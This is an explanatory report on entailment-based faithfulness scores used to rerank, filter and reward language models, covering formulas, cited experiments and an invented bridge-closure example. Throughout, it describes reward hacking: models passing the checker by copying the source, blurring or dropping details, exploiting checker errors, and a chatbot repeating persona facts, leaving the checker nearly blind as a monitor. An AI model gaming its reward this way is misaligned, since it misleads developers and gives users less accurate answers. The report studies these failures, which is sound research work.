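# Gaming entailment-based faithfulness scores used as rewards and filters

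## What is an entailment-based faithfulness score, and how does it become a training target?

An entailment-based faithfulness score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how well a source text supports what a language model wrote from it. The source may be a news article that the model summarizes, or passages that a search engine retrieved for a question. Researchers first used such scores to measure how often models add material not in the source. Developers now also use them to choose between candidate answers, clean training data and train models directly. A model can then raise its score without making its answers more accurate.

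Factual errors in machine-written summaries have persisted through several generations of models. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which up to 30% of such summaries distorted or invented facts. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5 to 19.2% when they summarized a given text.

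Faithfulness is a narrower property than truth. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls an output unfaithful if any span of it lacks support in the input, whether or not that span is true. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a summary that introduced Kevin O'Malley as an ambassador. He was one, but the article did not mention his job, so that part of the summary was unfaithful. Conversely, a summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful.

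### Premise, hypothesis and checker

In linguistics, sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. Language-technology researchers use a looser notion, as Poliak (2020) explains in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini set it out for a shared task in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* gives the usual wording: a text T entails a hypothesis H if, typically, "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". This report calls T the premise. When the score measures faithfulness, the source is the premise and the generated text, or one sentence of it, is the hypothesis.

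In one of the 2005 examples, the premise is that Cavern Club sessions paid the Beatles £15 for evenings and £5 for lunchtimes. This entails that the Beatles performed there at lunchtime. The entailment runs only one way, because the fact that they played at lunchtime implies nothing about their pay.

Two of the annotation rules matter for the rest of this report. First, the premise must support every part of the hypothesis. Second, a very probable inference is enough. For example, a premise about a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal counts as entailing that he died in 1993, although he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994.

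Many datasets divide failures of entailment into neutral and contradictory text. Poliak reprints an example in which the premise describes a woman talking on the phone while standing next to a dog. "A woman is on the phone" is labelled entailment, "A woman is walking her dog" is neutral because the premise leaves it open, and "A woman is sleeping" is a contradiction. A faithfulness score treats neutral and contradictory text alike, as unsupported. Huang and colleagues give an example of both in a summary of an earthquake report. The summary moved the quake from the north of Italy to the centre, which contradicts the article, and added seven deaths that were not in the article.

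The same survey traces the use of entailment for judging summaries to Falke and colleagues, who reasoned in 2019 that a summary is consistent if its source document entails it. The entailment models of the time judged summaries badly. Most of their training examples had a premise of one or a few sentences, whereas a summary has to be checked against a whole article. The models also relied on cues such as shared words.

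A checker is a model that takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns the probability that the first supports the second. Roit and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter checker that outputs the character 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise, and took the probability of the 1 as the score. Running a model that large on every sampled output in a training run is expensive, and smaller checkers soon followed. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a 770-million-parameter checker trained on factual errors that GPT-4 was instructed to write. Its reported accuracy matches GPT-4's at a four-hundredth of the cost.

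Checkers are usually tested on LLM-AggreFact, a set of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets that human annotators have labelled against a source document. Its metric is balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing scores 50. The best systems scored about 79.5 in November 2026, according to Hobbs and Hinson. Two commercial models that they ran individually each accepted about 89% of the supported claims but rejected only about 67% of the unsupported ones. Both researchers work for the company whose product they were testing. They also gave each model only one prompt, which they wrote themselves, so a better prompt might close part of the gap.

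### Two scores and an invented bridge

The simplest score is a single verdict on the whole output. Roit and colleagues, whose summaries are one sentence long, use the article as the premise and the entire summary as the hypothesis. This is crude for longer answers, because one wrong detail in ten sentences fails the whole answer, and the verdict does not show where the error is.

The more common score for long answers is the share of supported sentences. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, define it for an answer of n sentences as

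$$R = \frac{\text{number of sentences with } p \ge \kappa}{n}$$

where p is the checker's probability that the retrieved passages support a given sentence, and κ is a threshold, which they set to one half. A sentence whose probability reaches the threshold counts as supported. A sentence at 0.51 earns as much as one at 0.99. The count runs only over sentences that the answer contains, so nothing in the formula registers what an answer leaves out.

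An invented example makes this concrete. Its scores are those of an ideal checker, one that never errs. The source reads:

> The Harrow bridge closed on Monday after engineers found a crack in one cable. Repairs will cost about 2 million euros. The council expects the bridge to reopen in May.

Three models answer a question about the closure.

- Answer A: "The Harrow bridge has been shut since Monday. Engineers had discovered that one of its cables was cracked. Fixing it should cost around 2 million euros. Officials hope to open it again in March."
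- Answer B: "The Harrow bridge closed on Monday after engineers found a crack in one cable."
- Answer C: "A bridge was closed. Repairs are planned."

Answer A scores 3/4 because its last sentence is wrong, while Answers B and C both score 1. A gives the wrong month for the bridge's reopening, which is a real fault, but B and C give no information about when it reopens. Only A has useful information about the cost.

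B is a copy, so a measure of copying would be useful. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), a paper about a collection of 1.3 million news summaries, defines two. Both rely on going through the output from left to right and marking the longest run of words at each position that also occurs in the source. Coverage is the share of output words inside these runs, including runs of a single word. Density is the sum of the squared run lengths divided by the length of the output. This equals the average length of the run each output word belongs to, with words outside any run counted as zero. A ten-word summary with copied runs of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5.

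Applied to the bridge answers, with capitals and punctuation ignored:

| Answer | Share of supported sentences | Whole-text verdict | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, own words, one error | 0.75 | not supported | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| B, copied | 1 | supported | 1.00 | 14.00 |
| C, vague | 1 | supported | 0.57 | 0.57 |

B's density clearly shows that it is copied. For comparison, Roit and colleagues measured a density of 0.79 on a conventionally trained model's summaries of BBC articles, and 3.86 on summaries of Reddit posts. Coverage is harder to interpret, since C's is higher than A's only because its few words are common. Pham and colleagues use a related but stricter measure, the copy share, which counts only verbatim matches of at least five words. It is 1 for B and 0 for A and C. They call a sentence authored if less than half of it is copied, so every sentence in A and C counts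 as authored.

Neither overlap measure identifies C. To do that, the same researchers check each sentence against the question alone, without the source, and call the sentence vacuous if the checker still accepts it. For example, if the question were "When will the Harrow bridge reopen?", then "A bridge was closed" would be vacuous because the question already implies it.

### Ranking, filtering, rewarding

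A developer can use the score at three points. One is best-of-n reranking, in which the model writes n answers to the same prompt and the system shows the user the highest-scoring one. Of the three bridge answers, it would show B or C.

In data filtering, the developer runs the checker over existing pairs of source and output before training and discards those that fail. When Roit and colleagues did this to XSum, a dataset that treats the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary of the rest, 60% of the training set remained. Earlier work had found that the articles supported only about 20% of those summaries, and a model trained to imitate such data learns to add information that isn't in the source.

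The third use makes the score a reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the source and the words so far. It writes outputs, the checker scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This requires no human-written model answers. It is also the use that optimizes the score hardest, because a reranker can only pick among answers the model already tends to write, whereas reinforcement learning changes what the model tends to write, over thousands of rounds, toward whatever raises the score.

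Algorithms differ in how they judge whether a score is high. Roit and colleagues train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and compare each reward with its prediction. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) explains in its overview of methods that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and compares answers with one another. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If A, B and C formed a group, the mean would be 0.92 and the standard deviation 0.12. A would get an advantage of about −1.41, and B and C about +0.71 each. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the update lowers the probability of A's three correct sentences as well as the wrong one.

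Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, without sampling new answers during training. One answer in each pair is marked as preferred, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. Pham and colleagues use the faithfulness score to choose the preferred answer, and under that rule the pair of A and B teaches a model to prefer B.

Most recipes add a brake. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. In the version of Roit and colleagues each token contributes the logarithm of the starting model's probability for it divided by the policy's. If the starting model gave a word a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.4, the contribution is log(0.1/0.4), about −1.39. A weight α sets the balance:

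$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r^{\mathrm{NLI}} + \alpha\, r^{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first term is the checker's log-probability of entailment, given only at the last token of the summary, and the second is the penalty. The experiments used α values of 0.1 and 0.2. The starting model can already write a relevant, readable summary, and the penalty is meant to keep it from losing that ability while the reward corrects its facts. GRPO commonly includes a similar term. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a model for medical reasoning over retrieved evidence, combines GRPO with a faithfulness reward and a KL term.

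### Checker error and the gap in the objective

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Before running their experiments, Roit and colleagues predicted that hacking an entailment reward would likely produce summaries that copy more of the source or tell the reader less. Pham and colleagues have since observed such shortcuts in trained models. A model that gathers its own evidence may also be able to cite many observations for each claim until one happens to support it, which is why *MedAgent-R1* includes a retrieval budget.

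Gaming of this kind has two sources, which need different fixes. One is checker error, where the checker accepts text that the source does not support. Suppose a real checker accepted the March date in answer A because only the month differed from the source. A would score 4/4, and the policy would learn that wrong dates are fine. Kevin O'Malley's title is another example. Roit and colleagues found that their checker had accepted most additions of that sort, and suspected that it was drawing on its own background knowledge instead of the article. Training on the checker's verdicts cannot remove mistakes that the checker misses.

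The other source is a gap in the objective. The checker correctly passes the text because the source supports it, but the text is useless or merely copied. Answers B and C are both like this, and the definition of entailment guarantees that they will pass. Every sentence entails itself, so a verbatim copy passes. A plain statement also entails most of its vaguer versions, so "the Harrow bridge closed on Monday" supports "a bridge was closed". A perfect checker would therefore catch the wrong month in A but still give B and C full marks.

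A training algorithm could raise answer A's score from 3/4 to 1 by changing March to May, by deleting the last sentence, or by blurring it into "Officials hope to open it again at some point." All three changes earn the same reward, but only the first gives the reader the date. The policy has to read the source properly to correct the month, but it can raise the score without reading the source at all by deleting or blurring any sentence it is unsure about.

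The distinction also determines what a second checker can detect. Researchers often evaluate a trained policy with a held-out checker, one that played no part in training, on the assumption that it will not share all the first checker's mistakes. This can expose checker error but not B and C, which any competent checker will accept. Detecting those requires other measures, such as copy share, length or a human reader's opinion of the answer.

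Some cases fall between the two. Suppose a source says only that the council expects the bridge to reopen in May. The sentence "The bridge could reopen in March" is hard to refute from that source, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a reader would infer it. Because the working definition of entailment depends on what people would typically conclude, a policy that learns to write such sentences may be exploiting either a weak checker or a loose definition, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

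## What happens when a scorer ranks candidates or filters training data?

Ranking and filtering both use the faithfulness score to choose among existing texts, which limits how far either can move a model's output. For best-of-n reranking, a formula gives that limit.

### How hard best-of-n pushes

Best-of-n reranking leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each answer a user sees is the highest-scoring of n samples, so producing it takes n generations and at least n runs of the checker.

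The KL divergence measures how far reranking moves the output from the original model. It is the average, over the answers that the new procedure returns, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. To calculate it, give each possible answer a percentile u, the chance that a single sample from the model scores no higher. If scores never tie and every answer is individually rare, the percentile of one random sample falls evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by that amount, and never by more than n. Averaging the logarithm gives

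$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Many papers treated the expression as the exact divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, under a scorer that ranks 1 higher. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns 1 almost every time, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. They also showed that the scorer ranks the chosen answer above a single answer from the original model at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16.

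Ties matter for faithfulness scores because a four-sentence answer can only score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose a hypothetical model copies from the source in 10% of its answers, copies always pass the checker, and half of its other answers pass too. With a pass/fail score and random choice among ties, copies can't exceed 0.10/0.55, or 18%, of what users see, however many answers the system samples. With a graded score that ranks every copy above every other answer, the system returns a copy whenever at least one of the n samples is a copy.

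| Candidates (n) | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Copies shown, pass/fail score | Copies shown, graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 14.5% | 19% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 18% | 81% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 18% | 99.9% |

A real checker probably falls between the two columns, since it gives most copies a probability near the top but not always the highest one. Whether the score counts sentences over a threshold or averages raw probabilities could matter more than the number of candidates.

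A flawed scorer doesn't always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score equal to the true reward plus a constant. It still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting by it cannot lower quality on average. Harm requires an error that favours some kinds of answer over others. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which stronger selection always helps, always hurts, or helps up to a single point and hurts beyond it. The paper calls this point the hacking threshold.

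These errors are hard to spot from a scorer's accuracy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of reward models that were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. Two models pretrained from different random seeds chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. Each model also scored its own picks higher than the others did. These reward models were trained on human preferences about summaries and dialogue, so the size of the effect may differ for entailment checkers.

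### Entailment models as rerankers

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, ran an early test of entailment models as rerankers. For each sentence of a summary, they took the highest entailment probability that any single sentence of the article gave it, and they averaged these values over the summary:

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

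Here m is the number of sentences in the summary S, D is the article, and N(d, s) is the probability that article sentence d entails summary sentence s.

The articles came from CNN/DM, a collection of news stories with bullet-point highlights that are mostly excerpts from the text. For each of 200 articles, the researchers took five summaries from one summarizer, and crowdworkers marked each summary as correct or incorrect. In 107 cases the five included both kinds, so reranking could change whether the chosen summary was correct. They also built 373 pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence about the same content, and counted how often each model ranked the incorrect sentence higher.

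| Ranked by | Incorrect summary in first place | Incorrect sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 42.1% | – |
| Random order | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| DA | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| SSE | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| Humans | – | 16.1% |

BERT was the only one of the five models to help much. It replaced an incorrect first-place summary with a correct one in 25 cases and did the reverse in 10. ESIM was best on single sentences, but it fixed 23 first-place summaries and spoiled 20. The researchers didn't have the BERT model at hand for the test, so they used ESIM instead to rank 100 candidates for each of 100 articles. Incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. A difference of three summaries is too small to show harm, but there was clearly no gain.

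In one example from Falke and colleagues, an article reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. An incorrect summary claimed that the house was built for inspection. All five models gave this summary at least a 96% probability of entailment, and only BERT rated the correct alternative higher. Besides the models' reliance on shared words, the researchers suspected that they failed because news text differed too much from the models' training data.

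Researchers later tried to fix the entailment models. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) tested a standard entailment model on the same reranking data throughout its training. The model's accuracy on ordinary entailment rose steadily, but its reranking accuracy fluctuated. A model that judged each grammatical relation in the summary separately was more stable. In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, Barrantes et al. (2020) repeated the ranking test with models trained on a harder entailment dataset and reported significantly higher accuracy. Roit and colleagues later used an existing checker trained on the same dataset.

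Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, used metrics built for factual errors instead of entailment models. They reranked ten candidates from beam search, a decoding method that keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step. Ranking by one metric often overfitted to it and lowered the scores from other metrics, so they combined four, with weights fitted to human judgments of faithfulness. They also tested a lookahead method, which completes the summary for each possible next word and adds the completed summary's faithfulness score to that word's probability. Lookahead can produce summaries that aren't among the ten candidates. Both methods improved faithfulness on four automatic metrics and in human ratings.

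The lookahead score measures how closely each word of the summary resembles some word of the article. A verbatim copy scores close to the maximum, so the method favors the article's wording. Even a perfect error detector would probably have a similar effect. Among the three summarizers that Falke and colleagues checked, the two that wrote more in their own words made errors in about 25% of summaries, compared with 8% for the third, so a reranker that removes errors will tend to remove rewording as well. Reranking with a different scorer can reduce copying. *SummaReranker* (2022) trained a reranker to pick the candidate that does best on general measures of summary quality, such as ROUGE, which counts words shared with a human-written reference. It chose summaries that copied less than the original model's output, and human evaluators preferred them.

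Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, tried to reduce the influence of the source-based score. They drew 16 candidates and weighted a score against the source at 25% and agreement with 64 other summaries from the same model at 75%. Human evaluators preferred the results to those of other systems. The automatic gains are harder to interpret. On CNN/DM with sampled candidates, agreement raised an entailment metric from 4.5 to 10.4, but the same metric had been used to measure agreement. On a metric not used for selection, reranking by the source score alone reached 55.8, compared with 52.4 for the combination and 39.4 without reranking. That metric works on similar principles to the source score, so even this comparison is not fully independent.

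### Filtering and control codes on XSum

XSum, a set of roughly 200,000 BBC articles with summaries, was a natural test for filtering because many of the summaries add unsupported facts. As baselines for their reinforcement learning method, Roit and colleagues trained three versions of an 11-billion-parameter T5 model (a text-to-text language model from Google), one on all of XSum, one on only the 60% of examples that the checker accepted, and one on all of XSum with control codes. With control codes, each training article starts with a phrase that indicates whether the checker accepted its summary, and at test time every article starts with the phrase for an accepted summary.

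| | All data | Filtered | Control codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the checker accepts | 63.9% | 74.5% | 71.6% |
| Human ratings that find full support | 27.3% ± 5.0 | 31.3% ± 5.2 | – |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.8% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.9 |

Filtering raised the checker's score by almost 11 points but human-judged support by only 4, and the confidence intervals for the two human scores overlap. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries, and the intervals match a calculation that treats all 300 ratings as independent. Ratings of the same summary are likely to agree, so the intervals should probably be wider. The amount of copying barely changed, and the summaries became about one token shorter.

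The checker is a likely reason for the small gain. The same raters found only 23.6% of XSum's reference summaries fully supported. If the training set is similar, at most 39% of the examples that passed the filter (23.6 of every 60) would have satisfied the raters, and the filtered model was still learning mostly from summaries with unsupported details. Some of those details were minor, because Roit and colleagues told the raters to reject a summary for any slight deviation.

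*Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking* (2022) describes a finer approach than discarding whole examples. Goyal and Durrett trained a model to detect individual unsupported words and dropped only those words from the summarizer's training signal.

### What the filter discards

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) offers a control that the XSum experiment lacked. Its models wrote biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions from memory rather than summarizing a given source. The researchers split each training text into single claims, removed those that MiniCheck marked as unsupported by the matching Wikipedia text, and merged the rest. If no claims were left, they replaced the text with a refusal. Because filters discard different numbers of claims, the researchers trimmed every version of a training text to the same number of claims. They also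 trained on claims kept at random.

For biographies by Mistral-7B, a small open model, the share of supported claims was 29.6% before training, 53.4% after training on randomly kept claims and 69.5% after training on claims that MiniCheck accepted. Random selection produced about 60% of the improvement, probably because the model wrote much less. Its answers fell from 63 claims to about 12, and refusals rose from 1% to 28%. The checker made more of a difference in other cases. On medical definitions, for example, the same model went from 34.6% to 41.1% with random claims and to 60.9% with checked ones. But MiniCheck also graded the final answers, so the evaluation would miss the same kinds of errors as the filter.

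Filtering can also narrow what a model learns. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tested this with a classifier that detects the topics in a text and the sentiment toward each. Training on the more faithful half of a 10,000-example corpus, rather than a random half, reduced sentiment errors but also lowered topic recall from 0.438 to 0.371. *FaithLens* (2025), which trains a hallucination detector, warns that filtering for correctness can leave data concentrated on certain tasks and types of error, and adds a diversity criterion to counter this. Neither study trained a model that writes summaries, but a filter could plausibly narrow a summarization dataset in the same way by removing the examples that condense the most, since those are the easiest to get wrong.

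### Preference pairs and contrastive examples

A scorer can also create training signals from a model's own candidates, for example by choosing the preferred answers for DPO. The training algorithm receives only the ranked pair, not the reason for the ranking, so it reinforces every difference between the two answers, including length and copying.

Contrastive learning uses the whole ranking. Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, sorted candidate summaries from best (S₁) to worst by a factuality metric and added this loss to ordinary training:

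$$L = \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\bigl(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\bigr)$$

f(S) is the log-probability that the model assigns to a summary, adjusted for its length, and λ is a margin, which they set to 1. Suppose the metric prefers the copied bridge answer B to answer A, and the model currently gives B an f of −0.9 and A an f of −0.5. The loss for this pair is −0.5 + 0.9 + 1 = 1.4, and it reaches zero only when B's value is at least 1 above A's.

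With 1,000 training examples per dataset, an expert annotator judged a 0.99 share of the CNN/DM summaries factual, compared with 0.76 for a model trained the same way on ROUGE. On XSum, the share was about 0.5, compared with 0.38. Relevance was slightly lower than the ROUGE model's on CNN/DM and slightly higher on XSum. The results include no measure of copying or length, which matters most for CNN/DM, where a model could reach 0.99 by copying sentences. Roit and colleagues' comparison of smaller models gives some reason to suspect copying. CLIFF, a contrastive method that learns to tell reference summaries from deliberately corrupted ones, had a density of 1.21, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary T5 model. But the two started from different pretrained models, so contrastive training may not be the cause.

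### What selection cannot reach

Filtering, like best-of-n, can shift a distribution by only a limited amount. Keeping a share s of a dataset multiplies the weight of each remaining example by 1/s and moves the distribution by log(1/s) nats. For the XSum filter, the factor is 1.67 and the shift is 0.51 nats, which is more than best-of-2 but far less than the bound for best-of-16. If 5% of the original summaries were copies and all of them passed, copies would make up about 8% of the filtered set, so it's not surprising that the trained model copied no more than before.

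If a model produces a strange but high-scoring answer once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 sampling will return it at most 16 times in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments it moved models much further from their starting point than best-of-n did. In some runs, the score from a larger evaluation model fell while the training objective kept improving, which is a sign of reward hacking.

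Repeated selection can narrow the difference. Wan and colleagues trained a new model on the summaries their decoding methods chose, then applied the same methods to that model to produce training data for another. After two iterations, the new model's summaries were more faithful than the original system's. If each round used best-of-10 and the new model imitated the winners perfectly, a rare kind of answer, including one that relies on a shortcut, could become up to ten times as common with each round.

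Selection applies weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, which also limits its benefit. Using the same checker and starting model, Roit and colleagues raised the share of human ratings indicating full support to 56.6% with reinforcement learning, compared with 31.3% with filtering.

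## What happens when entailment is the reward in reinforcement learning?

The earliest entailment reward for summarization, in Pasunuru and Bansal's *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), compared the generated summary with a human-written reference summary instead of the source article. It used the reference as the premise and averaged the entailment probability over the generated summary's sentences. Pasunuru and Bansal reasoned that the article entails its reference, so whatever the reference entails must follow from the article too. They also tried the whole article as the premise, but this worked less well, probably because entailment models had trained on much shorter texts.

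Very short sentences got misleadingly high entailment scores, so the researchers multiplied the average score by the length of the generated summary divided by the length of the reference. At the same average score, halving a summary's length halves its reward. But the published formula doesn't cap this ratio, so a summary twice as long as the reference can get up to twice the reward of one that matches the reference's length.

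On CNN/DM, this reward raised the average entailment score from 27.2% to 29.0%. A reward based only on ROUGE raised it to 28.2%, so more than half of the small gain did not require rewarding entailment. The share of the model's four-word sequences that were absent from the article rose from 8.8% to 10.3%, so the model did not copy more.

### Chatbots and X-ray reports

In 2020, two groups applied the idea to other kinds of text. Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, trained a chatbot to stay consistent with a few facts about the character it plays, such as "i work as a car salesman". For a response r and a set p of facts, the consistency reward was

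$$R_1 = \frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{f \in p}\bigl(P_{\text{entail}}(f,r) - 2\,P_{\text{contradict}}(f,r)\bigr)$$

A friendly reply that has nothing to do with the facts gets a reward of about zero, and a reply that restates two facts gets about twice as much as a reply that restates one. When the researchers trained on this reward alone, the chatbot kept repeating that it fixes airplanes, whatever the other speaker wrote. With the fact "i like hunting", it just repeated the word "hunting". The facts support the statement about airplanes, so that failure comes from a gap in the objective. "Hunting" on its own isn't a statement, so checker error probably contributed to the second failure.

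The checker did not detect the problem. It classified 34.0% of this chatbot's fact–response pairs as entailment, compared with 14.1% for a version trained with a mixed reward. The mixed reward gave consistency a weight of 0.4 and divided the rest among relevance to the previous message, fluency and a penalty for repeated words. Seven human judges compared the mixed-reward version with the supervised chatbot on 100 examples. Consistent responses rose from 43.7% for the supervised chatbot to 52.7%, and contradictions fell from 17.7% to 14.0%, with no loss in ratings of language quality.

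In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to write reports from chest X-rays. An entailment model can't read an image, so they again used the human report as the premise. Their reward combines the share of medical terms in the generated report that the human report confirms with the share of medical terms in the human report that the generated report covers. Unlike the share of supported sentences, the second share falls if the model leaves findings out.

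The entailment model decides whether two matching terms appear in compatible statements. Adding it to the reward made the reports more cautious. It raised the precision of the reported findings from 46.3% to 50.3% but lowered recall from 73.2% to 65.1%, and the F1 score stayed at 56.7%. Two radiologists compared reports, but they saw only a simpler version of the model, trained without the entailment reward.

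### Scoring a summary against its article

Most reference summaries in XSum contain details the article doesn't support, so they make poor premises for an entailment check. Roit and colleagues used the article itself as the premise instead. By then, entailment checkers could process a whole news article.

Their policy and critic both start as copies of the supervised summarizer. The checker's reward arrives only at the last token, so the critic learns to predict it from an unfinished summary, which lets the algorithm assign credit to earlier words. Only the critic trains for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps, because an inaccurate critic would push the policy in harmful directions. The formula applies the KL penalty to each token separately, but in practice the researchers summed it over the whole summary, which made training more stable.

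The weight α looks small at 0.1, but its effect depends on how it compares with the weight on the checker. Let π₀ be the starting model's probability for a summary y, and p(y) the checker's probability that the article entails it. The policy that maximizes the expected reward is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\; p(y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The exponent is 9 for α = 0.1 and 4 for α = 0.2. Suppose two summaries of an article start out equally likely, and the checker gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.5. At the optimum, the first is about 470 times as likely as the second with α = 0.1, and about 15 times as likely with α = 0.2. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula explains why a small change in α has such a large effect. The formula also implies that two summaries with the same checker score keep their original odds relative to each other, even if the checker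 is wrong about one of them.

Roit and colleagues trained two main versions, one with α = 0.2 and a sampling temperature of 0.3, and the other with α = 0.1 and a temperature of 1. A higher temperature makes the policy sample less likely words more often. The ratings below come from the same human evaluation as those for the filtered model, and the automatic figures come from the whole test set.

| | Supervised model | RL, α = 0.2 | RL, α = 0.1 | Reference summaries |
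|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the checker accepts | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% | – |
| Q², a question-answering measure | 41.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 | – |
| Ratings: fully supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% | 23.6% |
| Ratings: captures the main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% | 62.6% |
| Ratings: concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% | 30.3% |
| Ratings: comprehensible | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| ROUGE-2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 20.0 | – |
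| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 | – |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% | – |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 | – |

### Better summaries and a less useful checker

The human ratings are good evidence of a real improvement. With α = 0.1, the share of ratings indicating full support from the article doubled from 27.3 ± 5.0 to 56.6 ± 5.6, and the confidence intervals are far apart. More summaries also captured the main idea. Q², which generates questions from the summary and checks the answers against the article, improved too, although it was not part of the reward.

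Copying increased only slightly, and with a density of 0.98, the policy was not lifting whole phrases. Roit and colleagues suggest that coverage rose because the policy dropped invented details, whose words are often missing from the article. ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with the reference, fell by almost 3 points. Because the references here are mostly unsupported by the articles, a more faithful model should match them less often, so the drop does not necessarily mean the summaries got worse.

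The conciseness result is harder to interpret. Raters judged whether a summary was comprehensible, fully supported, about the main idea, and free of unnecessary details, but not how much a reader learned from it. Dropping a place or a date can therefore improve the ratings for support and unnecessary details, and will rarely hurt the other two. Summaries became 18% shorter, and during training the policy often passed the checker by omitting a detail or making it vaguer. Shortening is a weaker explanation for the rise in the main-idea rating, since a shorter sentence has less room for the main idea.

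The checker also accepted 94.7% of the summaries, while people found full support in only 56.6% of their ratings. The difference, 38 points, is about the same as the 37 points for the supervised model, which might suggest that training didn't exploit the checker. But the number of unsupported summaries had fallen, so the checker was missing a larger share of them. Even if it accepted every summary that people found supported, it must also have accepted at least

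$$\frac{94.7-56.6}{100-56.6} \approx 88\%$$

of the ones they rejected. For the supervised model the same calculation gives 50%. The two percentages come from different samples, so this is only a rough estimate. It suggests that the checker could catch up to half of the bad summaries before training and only about one in eight afterwards. A developer who continued to use it as a monitor would see almost no problems.

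This doesn't necessarily mean that the policy learned to fool the checker. Training would have had the same effect if it had removed only the errors that the checker could detect. The raters' strict instructions also account for some of the gap, and all three raters agreed about support on only 60% of the examples.

The researchers examined the errors that remained in the version with α = 0.1. By majority vote, the raters found 39 of 100 summaries unsupported. In 28 of these, the error was a local addition, usually a name, number, place or role that wasn't in the article, such as Kevin O'Malley's job title. The checker had accepted most of these 28. Another 5 summaries contradicted the article, and 5 contained major inventions.

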